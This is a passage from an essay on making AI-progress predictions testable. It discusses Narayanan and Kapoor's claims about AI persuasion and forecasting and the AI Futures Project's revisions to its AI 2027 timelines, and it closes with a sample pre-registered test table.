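None of this concerned self-interest, since people can change their minds about a policy without harming themselves. The fourth experiment came closer, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. But participants gave up very little money, and many may simply have wanted to help. The result would have refuted a broad prediction that AI can't out-persuade experts, but it only weakens the narrower one that Narayanan and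 Kapoor made about persuading people to act against their self-interest.

### Were the qualifications fair?

The essay's qualifications about teams, simple tools and self-interest predate these results, so they are not after-the-fact excuses. They could still be unfair if they meant that no result could count against the prediction.

Teams are no problem, because an organiser can easily recruit one. The cup did not test teams, because its leading human entrants competed as individuals.

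Simple tools are a fair limit too, and they suggest a better experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared themselves. A new experiment could let debaters paste from a file of their own paragraphs, which is about as simple as a tool can be. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a good case that trained people with simple tools can keep up if the file closed the gap, and would lose this defence if it didn't.

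The restriction to self-interest is harder to test, because no ethics board would let researchers persuade people to give up their savings, but a small loss would be enough. Researchers could offer participants a choice between £10 and £6, then measure how often AI and human persuaders got them to take the £6. Narayanan and Kapoor should say beforehand whether this test would count. If they accept only serious harm, no responsible experiment can refute their prediction.

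The greatest difficulty comes from a point in their 2025 guide, that advances in AI will often improve human abilities and so could help both sides of the comparison. This is true, and their original essay had already included the use of tools in human ability. But a team that can use the AI it is competing against can copy its forecasts and never fall behind. If "trained humans" means such a team, nothing could count against the prediction. In the same guide they refer to "relatively simple computational tools" for forecasters, which rules out such a team if they keep to that limit.

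Organisers could also let the team use AI and compare its forecasts with those of the same AI alone. If the team did no better over several hundred questions, trained forecasters would no longer be contributing anything measurable, and it would be hard to maintain that AI had not outperformed them.

The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That goes too far for forecasting, where AI has only matched humans. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their defence in 2025, before an AI won the cup, so it doesn't show how they would answer the newer results. They could answer most convincingly by giving a number for "meaningfully" now, while the outcome is still open.

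### When the dates in AI 2027 move

The AI Futures Project has risked being proved wrong in a different way, by publishing dated predictions and grading them. It found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, or 75% by a calculation it trusts less. In 2025 it moved its forecast dates later, which a critic may call an attempt to rescue the forecast, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again, which a supporter may call a vindication.

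Either side has to check that the dates it compares refer to the same milestone. An Automated Coder should arrive before strong AGI, because it only has to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo's original median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031 were for a strong form of human-level AI. If both now gave 2029 for an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's forecast would seem to have moved a year later and Lifland's two years earlier, but both comparisons would be meaningless because the milestones differ.

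Forecasters should also revise their dates in proportion to the evidence. At 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 24 months ahead would take about 32 to 37 months, so the grading justifies a delay of roughly 8 to 13 months. A forecaster who moves the date by three years, or doesn't move it at all, needs a further reason.

A forecast date that keeps moving back isn't always a bad sign either. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 13% chance of happening each year, which gives it about a 50% chance of happening within five years. After a year without the event, their median date is still five years away, so it has moved back a year without the forecaster changing their mind. That year should still count against them. If a rival had given the event a 1% chance that year, the odds shift toward the rival by 0.99 to 0.87, or about 1.14 to 1.

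A better check is to track the probability a forecaster gives to a fixed statement, such as "an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2030". Quiet years should lower it a little, and breakthroughs should raise it, often by more. Forecasters who know they will lower it next year should lower it today. If someone's revisions always go the same way, they have probably been ignoring something. The AI Futures Project has moved in both directions, as we would expect of people who follow the evidence, but it has changed direction only once, and a second change would be more convincing.

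A revision becomes a rescue when it prevents any loss of confidence in the core claim. If progress is slower than the AI Futures Project predicted, the group should move some of its probability for self-improvement past 2035, which would lower its confidence in its core claim that self-improvement will happen by then. A forecaster who moves the median from 2028 to 2031 but remains 95% sure of self-improvement by 2035 has only spread the same confidence over fewer years. It would help if the group stated its probability of self-improvement by 2035 in every update. Treating fast progress in 2026 as support for the core claim, after dismissing slow progress in 2025 as a matter of timing, would also be a rescue.

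So far, the group's revisions look much more like honest updating than like rescues. It kept the original forecast on the record, graded it, and published an unflattering result. Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable record because they haven't given dates, which means they have none to revise but also get no credit for accuracy. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get them to give a probability for transformative AI by any particular year. It guessed from their comparison of AI with industrialisation and electricity that they might mean 50 to 100 years.

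### A form for recording a test

Two people who disagree can avoid much of this trouble by writing down, before the result is known, what they will observe, the threshold, the deadline, who will judge, and how probable the outcome is under each view. The example below turns the prediction about forecasting into such a test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | An AI forecasts elections and other geopolitical events better than a team of at least ten professional forecasters |
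| Threshold | The AI leads by at least 10 points on Metaculus's scale over 300 new questions. The organisers name the AI before the start. The team may use polls, spreadsheets and statistical models, but no language models |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Metaculus for the scores; for disputes, a panel of three with one member chosen by each side |
| Probability if the normal-technology view is right | 10% |
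| Probability if the rapid-transformation view is right | 60% |

Ten points is about the gap between ordinary professionals and the best human team on Alexander's scale, so a lead of that size would be hard to dismiss. The deadline is demanding but realistic. Alexander put the best AIs at about 31 points in July 2026 and professionals at 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would reach 46, ten points above professionals, around the end of 2027, a year before the deadline. Cup placings, trading profits and scores on old questions would not count for either side.

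The two probabilities are placeholders, and people who hold the views should replace them with their own. Alexander's 70% is the nearest published figure, but it has no exact threshold. With the numbers in the table, success for the AI would favour the rapid-transformation view by 6 to 1, and failure would favour the normal-technology view by 2.25 to 1. If Narayanan and Kapoor wrote 40% instead of 10%, success would favour the rapid-transformation view by only 1.5 to 1. But they would then be admitting, before anyone knew the result, that their own prediction had a 40% chance of failing by the end of 2028.
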